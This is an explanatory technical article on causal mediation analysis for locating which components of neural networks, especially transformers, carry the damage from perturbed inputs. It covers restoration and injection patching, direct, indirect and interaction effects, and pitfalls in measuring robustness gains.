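# Causal mediation analysis of neural network robustness to perturbed inputs

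## Perturbed inputs, robustness and the parts of a network

Causal mediation analysis of neural network robustness is a family of methods for finding which internal parts of a network account for whether and how its output changes when the input is perturbed. The perturbation may be fog over a photograph, two swapped letters in a question, or a deliberate attack. Researchers compare the network's computation on the original input (the clean run) with its computation on the altered input (the perturbed run), change one internal part directly, and check whether the output changes. The name comes from statistics, where mediation analysis splits the effect of a cause into the portion that passes through an intermediate variable and the portion that does not. Here the intermediate variable is a part of the network.

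### The parts

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. The resulting numbers are called activations, and a neuron is a position in a layer that holds one activation. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input, while the network computes new activations each time. A single model's activations can therefore differ between two inputs, but its weights cannot. If two models produce different activations for the same input, the difference comes from the models themselves, usually from their weights.

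Many neurons in a network respond to more than one thing. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. One hypothesis is that a network has more things to represent than it has neurons, so it represents them with overlapping combinations of neurons. Repairing a single neuron that noise has disturbed may therefore also alter something unrelated.

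Most of the experiments in this field concern transformers, the architecture behind today's language models and many image models. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (words or fragments of words, or square patches of an image) and keeps a list of numbers for each token. This list is the residual stream, and it works as a running sum. Each block of the network adds to it twice, as in the equations that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out:

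stream after the block = stream before the block + attention output + MLP output

The attention output comes from several attention heads working in parallel. Each head moves information between tokens. It computes how much each token should draw on each of the others, then mixes their information in those proportions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each token separately. It expands the stream into a longer list of numbers, passes each number through a nonlinear function, and shrinks the result back to the original size. The numbers in the longer list are usually called the transformer's neurons.

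The residual stream does no processing of its own. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the original embedding (the tokens turned into numbers) and everything the layers have written since. The difference between the perturbed run's stream and the clean run's is therefore also a sum, with one term for the embedding and one for every head and MLP. The largest term is not necessarily the one that most affects the output, because later blocks read what earlier blocks wrote and may erase some of it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of neurons and heads that read information from the stream and write back its negative.

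Because the stream is a running sum, information can also reach the output without passing through any given head or MLP. A component is any part of the network that an experimenter can change separately, such as a neuron, a head, a layer or a block of weights. The routes around a component are its bypass. A component is a mediator if some of the cause's effect on the output passes through it.

### Kinds of perturbation

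The standard test for images is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built from the ImageNet validation images in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. It has 15 corruptions, such as fog, motion blur and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. In *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026) tested three image classifiers on ten corruptions, some from ImageNet-C and some of their own that imitate failing sensors. Accuracy was 70 to 75% on clean ImageNet images and averaged 27 to 35% at severity 5. The drop varied widely with the type of corruption, since accuracy at that severity was only 5 to 9% with Gaussian noise but around 50% with patches masked out.

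A fair causal test needs a perturbation that leaves the right answer recoverable from the input, and severity 5 often doesn't. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves that level out of its tests because the damage often hides the object altogether. If fog has completely hidden a bird, the network's failure to recognize it can't be traced to a faulty component. Copying clean activations into the perturbed run then adds information that the input no longer contains, so any improvement is little evidence of where the processing went wrong.

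Sensor noise comes from the instrument. In satellite radar images, echoes from many small reflectors interfere and produce a grainy pattern called speckle. The measured intensity is the true reflectivity multiplied by a random factor that averages 1. In *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions*, Singh and Krishna (2026) generate artificial scenes with known reflectivity, so they can measure exactly how much of the scene a model loses to speckle and how much an intervention recovers.

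Typing errors are the everyday perturbation of text. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, use real keyboard layouts to simulate wrong keys, extra letters, missing letters and swapped letters, and leave numbers alone to avoid changing the question. Accuracy fell across 18 language models as the typo rate rose, but the size of the drop varied. The Qwen models' accuracy on school mathematics fell from about 40% to about 27% at a typo rate of 70%, while a 10% rate barely affected their performance at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Larger models are somewhat more robust. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, took words that each model could identify perfectly from a clean definition and put a typo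 into the definition. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 still identified 86% of its words, and the 27-billion-parameter version 95%. But *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) still found losses under Korean typos in a model with 235 billion parameters.

Typos also complicate the comparison between clean and perturbed runs, which no longer line up token for token when a word like "young" (one token) becomes "youneg" (two tokens). To address this, Tsuji and colleagues added a third set of inputs, spelled correctly but split into as many tokens as the misspelled version.

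Scanning introduces rougher errors. Anvari (2026), in *From Pixels to Pairs*, describes how software that reads text from page images swaps characters, breaks words apart, corrupts digits and jumbles the reading order. In *When Harness Beats Scale, and When Reading Beats Both* (2026), the same model's answer score on the same tasks fell from 0.825 to 0.244 when its text came from degraded scans.

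An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input that an algorithm has optimised to cause a mistake. The algorithm may change every pixel, but only by a tiny amount, commonly 8/255 of the brightness range, and it searches within that limit for a change that flips the classification. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports a standard network with 94.78% accuracy on clean images from CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and 0% under attack. Robust accuracy is the share of test images for which no successful change exists. Since no attack can try every allowed change, the measured figure is an upper bound. Hendrycks and Dietterich contrast attacks, which test a network's worst-case performance, with common corruptions such as fog and blur, which test its average case.

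### Corruption drop and robustness gain

A model's corruption drop is its clean performance minus its perturbed performance. A fragile model that scores 90% on clean inputs and 50% on perturbed inputs has a drop of 40 points, and a robust model that scores 88% and 78% has a drop of 10 points. The robustness gain is the fragile model's drop minus the robust model's, which is 30 points here.

The same 30-point gain can also be split between perturbed and clean inputs. The robust model is 28 points more accurate on perturbed inputs. The other 2 points come from its slightly lower accuracy on clean inputs, which leaves it less to lose. That is harmless here, but the gain can make a bad model look good. A model that guesses with 10% accuracy on both clean and perturbed inputs has a drop of zero, and so a gain of 40 points over the fragile model.

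In real comparisons, part of the reduction in an accuracy drop can come from lower clean accuracy. Adversarial training, the most common defence, feeds attacked images to a network while it learns. In *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), 98 such networks for CIFAR-10 average 87.49% on clean images and 53.44% under attack, a drop of about 34 points. That drop is roughly 61 points smaller than the one for the standard network of Salvatore and colleagues, but 7 of those points come from lower clean accuracy. An intervention can produce the same effect inside one model. When Tsuji and colleagues switched off the neurons in the smallest Gemma 2 that responded most specifically to typos, accuracy fell from 100% to 84% on clean inputs and from 86% to 73% on misspelled ones. The drop caused by typos shrank from 14 points to 11 only because clean accuracy fell further than accuracy on misspelled inputs.

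Perturbed accuracy alone can make a network look more robust when it is only more accurate overall. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that ResNet-50, a network from 2015, made on average about 77% as many errors on corrupted images as AlexNet, from 2012. But ResNet-50 also made far fewer errors on clean images, and when they measured each network's decline from its own clean score, it was no more robust than AlexNet. Judging a robustness gain therefore requires the clean and perturbed accuracy of both networks being compared.

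### Two causal questions

The 40-point drop and the 30-point gain each invite the question "which component is responsible?", and these are separate questions.

Explaining the drop involves one model with fixed weights and two inputs, one clean and one perturbed. The perturbation is the cause, and the aim is to find which component mediates its effect on the output. Explaining the gain requires two models, both run on the same clean and perturbed inputs. The cause is then whatever distinguishes the models, typically a difference in training, and the aim is to find which component mediates the difference between their drops. *Weight Patching* (2026) makes a similar distinction between the usual experiment, which runs one model on a clean and a corrupted input, and its own, which runs a base model and a specialised model on a fixed input.

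The component that carries the damage in the fragile model need not be the one that makes the robust model robust. Suppose that noise disrupts an attention head in the fragile model's third block, and that restoring the head's clean activation recovers 30 of the 40 lost points. This head carries damage. Suppose also that the robust model started as a copy of the fragile one, and that further training left the head's weights unchanged but altered the first layer so that it removes the noise before it reaches the head. Swapping the head's weights between the two models would then have no effect, because they are identical. The robustness comes from the change to the first layer. Retraining the head in the fragile model might still help, but it would not reproduce that change.

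A component can also account for the same 10 points of damage in both models. It then contributes to each model's drop but not to the gain.

Adversarial attacks are tailored to one model, which makes it harder to compare a robust model with a fragile one. If each model is tested on its own attack, the two receive different perturbed inputs, and part of the measured gain may reflect the difference between the attacks. If both are tested on images made to fool the fragile model, the robust model may look better than it is.

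*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (Gao, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a network's internals closely but leaves the second question open. The study trained an image transformer further on blurred pictures. Accuracy on new blurred pictures rose by about 10 points, from 64.9% to 75.3%, with little or no change on clean ones. The gain did not extend to noise. After the training, the correct class emerged at an earlier layer and attention spread differently over the image, while the learned features looked much the same. Either change could have produced the gain or been a by-product of whatever did. The study compared the two models without altering anything inside them, so it can't distinguish between these possibilities.

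### Why correlation is not enough

A component's sensitivity is how much its activation changes under a perturbation. Sensitivity is easy to measure and gives a reasonable first guess at which components matter, but a component can change a lot without affecting the output. It may write into a part of the stream that no later component reads, or a later component may cancel what it wrote. Singh and Krishna found 36 neurons in a radar model that respond selectively to speckle. Resetting them to their clean values made performance slightly worse, recovering −2.5% of the drop caused by corruption. Resetting a different set of 64 neurons recovered 44.1%.

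Another mistake is to assume that the stage that appears to change most is where the harm happens. Zhang and colleagues tested concept bottleneck models, in which an encoder turns the image into an embedding, the next stage scores it against a list of concepts, and the final stage chooses a class from the concept scores alone. Under the harshest corruptions, the embedding kept much of its direction, while the top-ranked concept changed in 82 to 91% of ImageNet pictures. This difference doesn't locate the harm in the concept stage. The stages form a single chain with no bypass, so each carries all of the damage, and restoring either the whole embedding or all the concept scores would bring back the clean answer.

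Researchers have to change a component to find out what it contributes. Activation patching replaces a component's activation during one run with its value from another, for instance by putting a clean activation into a perturbed run. Weight transplantation replaces a component's weights in one model with the matching weights from another. Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting its activation to zero or another uninformative value, or by deleting its weights.

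## Direct effects, indirect effects and their interaction

Activation patching between a clean run and a perturbed run can go in two directions. Restoration puts a component's clean activation into the perturbed run, and injection puts its perturbed activation into the clean run. Researchers use both to estimate how much of the damage from the perturbation passes through the component, but the two estimates can be very different. Mediation analysis explains the difference.

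The clean input is a and the perturbed input is a′. Y(a) is the network's output on the clean input, expressed as one number, such as the score of the correct answer, and M(a) is the activation of component M in that run. Y(a′) and M(a′) are the same quantities for the perturbed input. The most important expressions combine the two inputs. For example, Y(a, M(a′)) is the output when the input is clean but M has the activation it would have on the perturbed input, while the paths that bypass M still carry information from the clean input.

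### Origins in medicine

Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, provided the basis for separating the two kinds of effect in epidemiology. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) illustrates their idea with a trial in which smokers quit. Quitting lowers the risk of a heart attack, partly by preventing high blood pressure and partly in other ways. To isolate the benefit that comes in other ways, one imagines people who quit but whose blood pressure stays as it would have been had they kept smoking. The reduction in risk that remains is the pure direct effect.

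In *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), Pearl renamed this the natural direct effect and defined a matching indirect effect. In his example, a drug causes headaches, so patients take aspirin, which also affects the disease. Withholding the drug but giving each patient as much aspirin as they would have taken with it isolates the indirect effect, because any change must then come from the aspirin.

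Doctors can't run this experiment, because they would have to treat an untreated patient to learn how much aspirin that patient would take on the drug. Robins and Greenland showed that even a crossover trial, which gives each patient both treatments in turn, can't separate the direct and indirect effects without special assumptions. Such a trial can show a patient's outcome with the drug and without it, but not the outcome if the patient went without the drug and took the amount of aspirin they would have taken on it.

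In a neural network, all of these outcomes can be measured, because the experimenter can run the same input as often as needed with the same weights and set any component to any value. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues made this point in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), when they brought the method to large language models. They studied gender bias in GPT-2, a family of models OpenAI released in 2019. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" about 0.14 times the probability of "she". When they changed "nurse" to "man", the ratio rose to about 13.1. They then kept "nurse" in the sentence but set selected neurons to their values from the "man" sentence, to measure how much of the rise each one produced. A similar experiment on attention heads used sentences in which only a pronoun changed. In the small version of GPT-2, changing 10 of the 144 heads had as much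 effect as changing them all.

### Five effects from four runs

Every effect in the table below comes from the outputs of the clean, perturbed, restoration and injection runs.

| Effect | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect (TE) | Y(a) − Y(a′) | What the perturbation costs |
| Pure indirect effect (PIE) | Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′) | What restoring M wins back |
| Pure direct effect (PDE) | Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′) | What a clean bypass wins back while M stays perturbed |
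| Natural indirect effect (NIE) | Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) | What injection into M costs |
| Interaction (INT) | Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′) | What depends on M and the bypass changing together |

If Y is accuracy and the effects are averaged over a test set, the total effect (TE) is the drop in accuracy caused by corrupting the inputs. All five effects are defined for a single model, so they can't explain a gain in robustness from one model to another.

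Adding up the formulas gives two identities:

NIE = PIE + INT

TE = PIE + PDE + INT

Restoration therefore leaves the interaction out, while injection credits all of it to M. The two methods agree only when the interaction is zero.

The name NIE has two meanings in the literature, so the formula is a safer guide than the name. The table follows *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026), which uses NIE for what injection measures. Pearl used NIE for the quantity that the table calls PIE, and Vig and colleagues followed him. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* avoids the ambiguity by calling the two quantities the pure and the total natural indirect effect.

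Which effect counts as "pure" depends on the choice of baseline. Vaidyanathan and colleagues take the perturbed run as the baseline and ask what the clean input adds. If the clean run were the baseline instead, injection would measure the pure effect and restoration would include the interaction. The other effects would change sign, but INT would keep its value. Counting the interaction under injection is therefore a convention, although the interaction itself is a property of the network and the two inputs.

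### Three toy outputs

Suppose that M and its bypass B both equal 1 in the clean run and 0 in the perturbed run. Restoration then gives M = 1 and B = 0, and injection gives M = 0 and B = 1. The results depend on how the network combines them:

| Output Y | TE | Restoration (PIE) | PDE | Injection (NIE) | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2M + B + MB | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| max(M, B) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
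| MB | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose Y = 2M + B + MB, where M and B are each 1 when clean and 0 when perturbed. The output is then 4 on the clean input and 0 on the perturbed input. M contributes 2 by itself, B contributes 1 by itself, and their interaction adds 1 only when both are clean. Restoring the clean value of M in the perturbed run raises the output by 2. Injecting the perturbed value of M into the clean run lowers it by 3, because this removes both M's own contribution and the interaction.

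With Y = max(M, B), the bypass is a perfect backup. Injection does not change the output, because B alone keeps it at 1. An experimenter who ran only that test would conclude that M is irrelevant, even though restoring M fully recovers the output.

When Y = MB, the output requires both M and B. Restoring M has no effect while B is still perturbed, but injecting a perturbed M into the clean run destroys the output. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015) give a biological example in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*. Clownfish are all born male, and one adult male in a group turns female. Males are needed both to produce the female and to mate with her, so their effect on the number of offspring is entirely interaction. Ikram and VanderWeele conclude that interaction can describe a real biological process, although statisticians often treat it as a nuisance.

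A zero from injection may thus mean that M has a backup, and a zero from restoration may mean that M depends on another part that is still perturbed. The scores of different components also don't have to add up to the total. In the backup example, restoring either M or B alone recovers 1 point, so their scores sum to 2, though the perturbation removed only 1 point in all. Injection double-counts in the same way in the MB example.

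### Why transformers have interactions

Direct and indirect effects can interact only if some path from input to output bypasses the mediator. The concept bottleneck models described earlier have no such path, so restoring a whole stage and injecting a whole stage give the same answer. In a transformer, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out, the residual stream provides a bypass around every head and MLP. For an MLP, the bypass is the stream that enters it, and for a head, it is the stream that enters its layer plus the output of the other heads in that layer.

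The geometry of the four runs determines how large the interaction can be. Let δM be M's clean output minus its perturbed output, and let δB be the same difference for the bypass. Relative to the perturbed run, the stream is shifted by δM under restoration, by δB under injection, where only the bypass is clean, and by δM + δB in the clean run. The four streams are therefore the corners of a parallelogram.

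PIE is the change in output along one side of this parallelogram, where the bypass is perturbed. NIE is the change along the opposite side, where the bypass is clean. The two sides are parallel and equally long, so the changes can differ only if the output responds differently to M as the bypass moves. That is a matter of curvature, which second derivatives measure:

INT = δMᵀ H̄ δB

|INT| ≤ ‖δM‖ × ‖δB‖ × (the greatest curvature within the parallelogram)

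H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the stream, averaged over the parallelogram. In the toy output MB, the relevant second derivative is 1 and both shifts have length 1, so the interaction is 1. The interaction is zero if M does not change, if the bypass does not change, or if their effects on the output are additive.

These two formulas require a smooth output. The usual operations in a transformer are smooth, but many image networks use the ReLU function, which has a sharp corner at zero. The toy output max(M, B) also has a corner, along the line M = B. It is linear on either side of that line, so it has no curvature there, yet its interaction is −1. Accuracy is not smooth either, because a prediction changes abruptly from wrong to right. The bound does not apply in such cases, although the definition of INT still does.

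Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved the activations of six heads from their clean to their perturbed values. The interaction grew roughly in proportion to how far the activations had moved, as the formula predicts when the bypass shift stays fixed and the curvature varies little.

The bound also suggests that restoration and injection should mostly agree under mild perturbations, such as light blur. If a perturbation becomes half as strong and both shifts halve, the bound on the interaction falls to about a quarter, while the effect of restoring M usually falls only to about half. Under heavy blur, restoration and injection may diverge, but the bound is only an upper limit, so they need not. These predictions are inferences, because the experiments changed words in prompts and did not add noise, blur or typing errors.

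Whether a perturbation is mild depends on how far it shifts the network's activations. Even a barely visible adversarial attack can shift them enough to change the predicted class, so an experimenter should measure these shifts before assuming that the interaction is small.

### How far the two rankings diverge

Researchers often use these scores to rank components. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads of several language models by PIE and by NIE, then compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and near 0 for unrelated ones.

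The closer the two prompts were, the better the rankings agreed. In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.996 for subject-verb agreement, where the prompts differ in whether one word is singular or plural. It was 0.603 for gender bias and 0.513 for a task in which the model must name a year later than a given one.

In a fourth task, indirect object identification, the correlation depended heavily on the perturbation. The model must complete a sentence such as "After Anna and Tom left the office, Tom sent a letter to" with "Anna". When the perturbed prompt swapped the names, the correlation was 0.919. When it replaced them with new names, none repeated, the correlation fell to 0.509. In the larger GPT-2 medium it was 0.15, so a head's rank on one measure was a poor predictor of its rank on the other.

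One standard test of whether a method finds the right components uses small transformers compiled from a known program. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 of these and found essentially no interaction in 99. The compiler stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, so the effects of different components mostly add. A method could therefore do well on these models and still fail on a trained one, where components may interact more.

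### What each method misses in GPT-2 small

Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small is a good place to look for these errors, because Wang and colleagues had already worked out the roles of 26 heads by hand, partly by disabling whole groups of heads together. Name mover heads copy the right name to the output. Induction heads help detect that a name has occurred twice, and S-inhibition heads use this information to steer the name movers away from the repeated name. Wang and colleagues also found backup name movers by disabling the main ones.

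Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured each head on 1,000 pairs of prompts, with new names in the perturbed version. The output was the difference between the model's scores for the right and the wrong name. The table lists six of the heads, with their ranks out of 144 in brackets. L9H6 means head 6 in layer 9.

| Head | Role | Restoration (PIE) | Injection (NIE) | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.58 (1st) | 0.29 (12th) | −2.28 |
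| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.09 (2nd) | −0.47 (142nd) | −1.56 |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | 0.48 (4th) | 0.11 (20th) | −0.37 |
| L9H0 | Backup name mover | 0.08 (12th) | −0.02 (128th) | −0.10 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.02 (19th) | 1.08 (2nd) | 1.06 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 (133rd) | 1.21 (1st) | 1.24 |

Injection undervalues the name movers and their backups. Four of the backup heads that behave much like name movers rank between 4th and 12th by restoration but between 15th and 128th by injection. L9H6, one of the main name movers, ranks third from last by injection.

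Conversely, restoration can miss heads that injection finds. Nine heads, including L5H5, help to detect the repeated name. All nine rank in the top 26 by injection, but only L5H5 does by restoration. These heads resemble M in the toy output MB because what they compute is useful only if other heads can use it.

The choice of perturbed prompt probably explains part of this pattern. The new prompt contains neither of the original names. Restoring a name mover puts the missing answer back, whereas restoring an induction head can at most help later heads look for a name that is missing from the prompt. L9H9's high restoration score may therefore partly reflect the information that the experimenter put back. A perturbation that leaves the answer recoverable, such as a typo in another word, might produce a different ranking. Swapping the names instead of replacing them almost eliminated the interactions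 and moved all four induction heads out of the top 26 by injection.

INT compares a head with everything around it at once, so it can't identify which other head takes over, and a negative value doesn't prove that a head backs up the name movers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked for backup behavior by injecting perturbed activations into all three main name movers and measuring the other heads again. Three of the four backups that resemble name movers, including L10H10 and L9H0, mattered about as much as before. A different backup head, L10H2, had an interaction of only −0.07, yet its injection effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31.

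### Changing several components at once

Finding such partners requires changing components together. For components A and B, Vaidyanathan and colleagues write the cost of injecting perturbed activations into both as

cost of both = NIE(A) + NIE(B) + xINT(A, B)

where xINT is the cross-interaction. If A and B back each other up, losing both costs more than the separate losses suggest, and xINT is positive. If the output needs both, the second loss adds little, and xINT is negative. These signs are the reverse of those for INT in the toy examples, because xINT starts from the clean run and counts what is lost.

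In the task of naming a later year, two MLPs have overlapping effects. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the output of one early MLP with its average over perturbed prompts, the score gap between valid and invalid years fell by 0.374. Doing the same to the other MLP lowered it by 0.517. Replacing both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects, so testing each MLP alone understates their combined importance.

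A group of three components has three pairwise interactions and one three-way interaction, and a group of n components has 2ⁿ − n − 1 interactions in total. The 26 heads above have more than 67 million, so measuring every one is impractical.

Experimenters can still measure the interaction between two whole groups of heads. Injecting perturbed activations into the 26 heads lowered the score gap between the right and wrong names by 4.75 points, but injecting them into all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help when the 26 are intact, and perturbing them then lowers the gap by 1.44 points. Once the 26 are perturbed, the other heads push the model towards the wrong name, and perturbing them as well raises the gap by about 1.08 points.

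Vig and colleagues had already found that the separate effects of all the neurons in GPT-2 small added up to 4.0, but changing all of them together had an effect of 112.3. They concluded that neurons work in synergy. For attention heads, the sum of the separate effects was close to the joint effect, which they took as a sign that heads work mostly independently.

Part of this contrast may come from their measure, which was the proportional change in a ratio of probabilities. Suppose two neurons each double the ratio and together quadruple it. Each has an effect of 1 (a 100% increase), but their joint effect is 3. On a logarithmic scale, the joint effect would equal the sum of the separate effects. The distortion is greatest when effects are large, and the total effect in GPT-2 small was 112.3 in the neuron experiment but about 0.25 in the experiment on heads. An interaction can therefore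 depend on the scale used to measure the output as well as on the network.

### Redundant causes and broken chains

Philosophers knew of the backup problem long before researchers began patching networks. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) retells the standard example, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and either rock alone would break it. The bottle would still shatter if only one throw were removed, so a test that removes one cause at a time finds no cause. This is called overdetermination, and it matches the toy output max(M, B).

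In preemption, a related case, Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's would have had the same effect a moment later. Mueller counts backup heads as preemption because they take over when the main heads fail. An experimenter can uncover preemption by disabling the components already found and seeing which others start to matter. Overdetermination is harder to uncover because there is no obvious place to start.

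Mueller recommends testing in both directions, by removing a component's activity where it is present and adding it where it is absent. This is enough in the toy examples, where restoration detects every component that injection misses, and vice versa. It may not be enough in a network whose output needs one of two backups and also a third component. If the perturbation has damaged all three, restoring one backup has no effect on the output because the third component is still damaged. Injecting the damage into one backup during a run on the clean input doesn't change the output either, since the other backup still works. Only testing several components together would reveal either backup.

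It is less clear how often complete redundancy occurs. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that components with similar effects usually each contribute measurably. The two MLPs in the year task are an example, since they overlap but each still has an effect alone.

Mueller also warns that if A causes B and B causes C, A does not necessarily cause C. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking caused the survival, but the boulder did not cause the survival, since the hiker would also have lived without it. Similarly, a perturbation may change one head, which changes a second head that affects the output, even though the first head has no effect on the output. Researchers therefore have to test the whole chain as well as each link. Effects do carry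 through the chain if the middle link lies on every route from the first cause to the output and the first cause can set it to any of its possible values. The whole residual stream between two layers lies on every route, but single neurons and heads rarely do.

Keeping only components that affect the output can also miss what feeds into those components. Mueller studied how Pythia 70M, a small language model, continues numbered lists. A previous analysis had found an internal feature that promotes the next item, but not what fed it, because that analysis kept only components that affect the output. Mueller measured effects on the feature itself and found earlier features that detect individual numbers, then lists of numbers, then rising sequences.

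The hiker example also models robustness. Let the clean input be a path without a boulder, the perturbed input a path with one, and M the ducking. The hiker survives in both runs, so TE is 0. Restoring M to its clean value means the hiker does not duck when the boulder comes, so the output falls from 1 to 0 and PIE is −1. Injection makes the hiker duck on an empty path, which leaves the output at 1. The interaction is 1, which cancels the negative PIE. A component that compensates for noise would produce the same pattern. It would change when noise arrives, and restoring its clean value would make the output worse. Researchers who study only the inputs on which a network fails could easily overlook such a component, because its effect is on inputs where performance never dropped.

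## Activation patching between a clean and a perturbed run

Restoration and injection are both forms of activation patching. The experimenter needs a clean input, its perturbed version, a component to test and a number that scores the output. Restoration then goes like this:

1. Run the network on the clean input and store its activations.
2. Run it on the perturbed input and record the score.
3. Run the perturbed input again, but overwrite the chosen component's activation with the stored clean one.
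4. Let everything downstream recompute, and record the new score.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for the next component.

For injection, the experimenter stores activations from the perturbed run and overwrites the component during the clean run.

Step 3 changes nothing upstream of the component, but the clean activation already reflects clean processing in every earlier layer, so components near the output tend to score well wherever the damage began. In an extreme case from *Refit the Probe* (2026), restoring the last block of a small language model at the position that gives the answer recovered exactly 100% of the lost score, because only a fixed readout follows that block. This result confirms just that the code works. Restoring the second-to-last block instead recovered about 98%.

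In a transformer, "the output of a block" can mean the whole residual stream after the block or only what the block added to it. Overwriting the whole stream also replaces the input that the skip connection carried past the block. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) avoids this by keeping the stream that enters the block and swapping only the block's contribution.

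### The cost of a sweep

Each patch takes one forward pass (one run of the network from input to output), so testing n components on one pair of inputs takes n + 2 passes. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, 144 heads and 36,864 MLP neurons, so a sweep takes 14 passes for whole layers, 146 for heads and 36,866 for neurons. Testing each neuron separately at every position of a 100-token prompt takes about 3.7 million passes. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on a 1,024-token prompt. The experimenter must repeat the sweep for every pair in the test set.

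### Choices that change the answer

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) advises starting with large components, such as the residual stream at one layer and position, and moving to heads and neurons only where the large ones matter.

Restoring only the corrupted positions can lead an experimenter to conclude wrongly that later layers play no part. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained a ten-layer transformer to continue number sequences and then corrupted some of the numbers. In the first layer, restoring a corrupted position changed the correct answer's logit (its raw score before conversion to a probability) about 20 times as much as restoring an uncorrupted one. Three or four layers later, restoring corrupted positions had almost no effect, and most of the effect came from restoring uncorrupted ones. By the last layers,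 nearly all the effect came from restoring the position where the model makes its prediction. Garg and Beck found the same shift in pretrained language models.

The direction of patching also matters, because restoration leaves out the interaction and injection includes it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with an imaginary network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron combines the two words. If the perturbed input replaces both words with random ones, injection shows that the two word embeddings, the head and the neuron all matter. Restoring one component at a time identifies only the neuron, because restoring the head still leaves "Peace" missing. Restoration can thus find a single component that carries all the necessary information, while injection also finds the components that feed into it.

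The choice of donor, the run that supplies the activation, determines which effects the patch tests. If the donor and recipient differ only in blur, the patch tests the effect of blur, but if they also show different objects, it tests the effect of the object too. In the radar experiments, Singh and Krishna found that patching in clean activations from the wrong scene made reconstruction worse. The astronomy study deliberately uses an image of a different galaxy as the donor, which is reasonable for testing how a model uses images but would be a poor test of robustness to noise.

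The perturbation must also be strong enough to change the answer; otherwise there is nothing for patching to restore. One early method added random noise to a prompt's embeddings. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding by Zhang and Nanda (2023) that with slightly weaker noise, the model recovered the right answer without patching.

Heimersheim and Nanda prefer to measure the output by the logit difference, which is the correct answer's logit minus a wrong answer's. Components add to the residual stream, and the logits depend on the stream almost linearly, so a component's contribution to the logit difference stays fairly stable. Probability is less stable, since adding 2 to a logit may raise it by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Probability can also hide harmful components, because a harmful patch can hardly lower the correct answer's probability if it is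 already near zero, a point that Rathi and Yu attribute to Zhang and Nanda in *What Can Activation Patching Tell Us About Adversarial Examples?* Accuracy is cruder still, since it shows no effect for a component that moves the answer most of the way to the threshold and a full effect for one that moves it the rest of the way.

Nanda points out in *Attribution Patching* that the logit difference can also mislead, because a patch can improve it by damaging the network. Suppose the difference is +3 in the clean run and −3 in the perturbed run. A patch that breaks the network and sets every logit to zero brings the difference to 0, which looks like recovery of half the drop. Adversarial attacks make this error more likely because they can leave a network very confident in the wrong class. It is therefore worth checking that the correct class's logit also rises.

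### Perturbed images as ready-made pairs

For an artificially perturbed image, the clean input is the original image, and each region usually stays in the same position. In most language experiments, by contrast, the researcher has to write a second prompt that differs from the first in exactly the right way.

*On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) uses such pairs to test models that answer questions about images. For 100 images under each of 15 corruptions, the study restores the attention or MLP output of one image encoder block at a time. It treats each component's recovery as the most that repairing that component alone could achieve, on the grounds that the clean activation is the best possible correction. But while the rest of the network is still perturbed, a different value might score higher by compensating for damage elsewhere. Because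 the images were corrupted at severity 5, some of the recovery may also come from restoring information that the corruption had removed.

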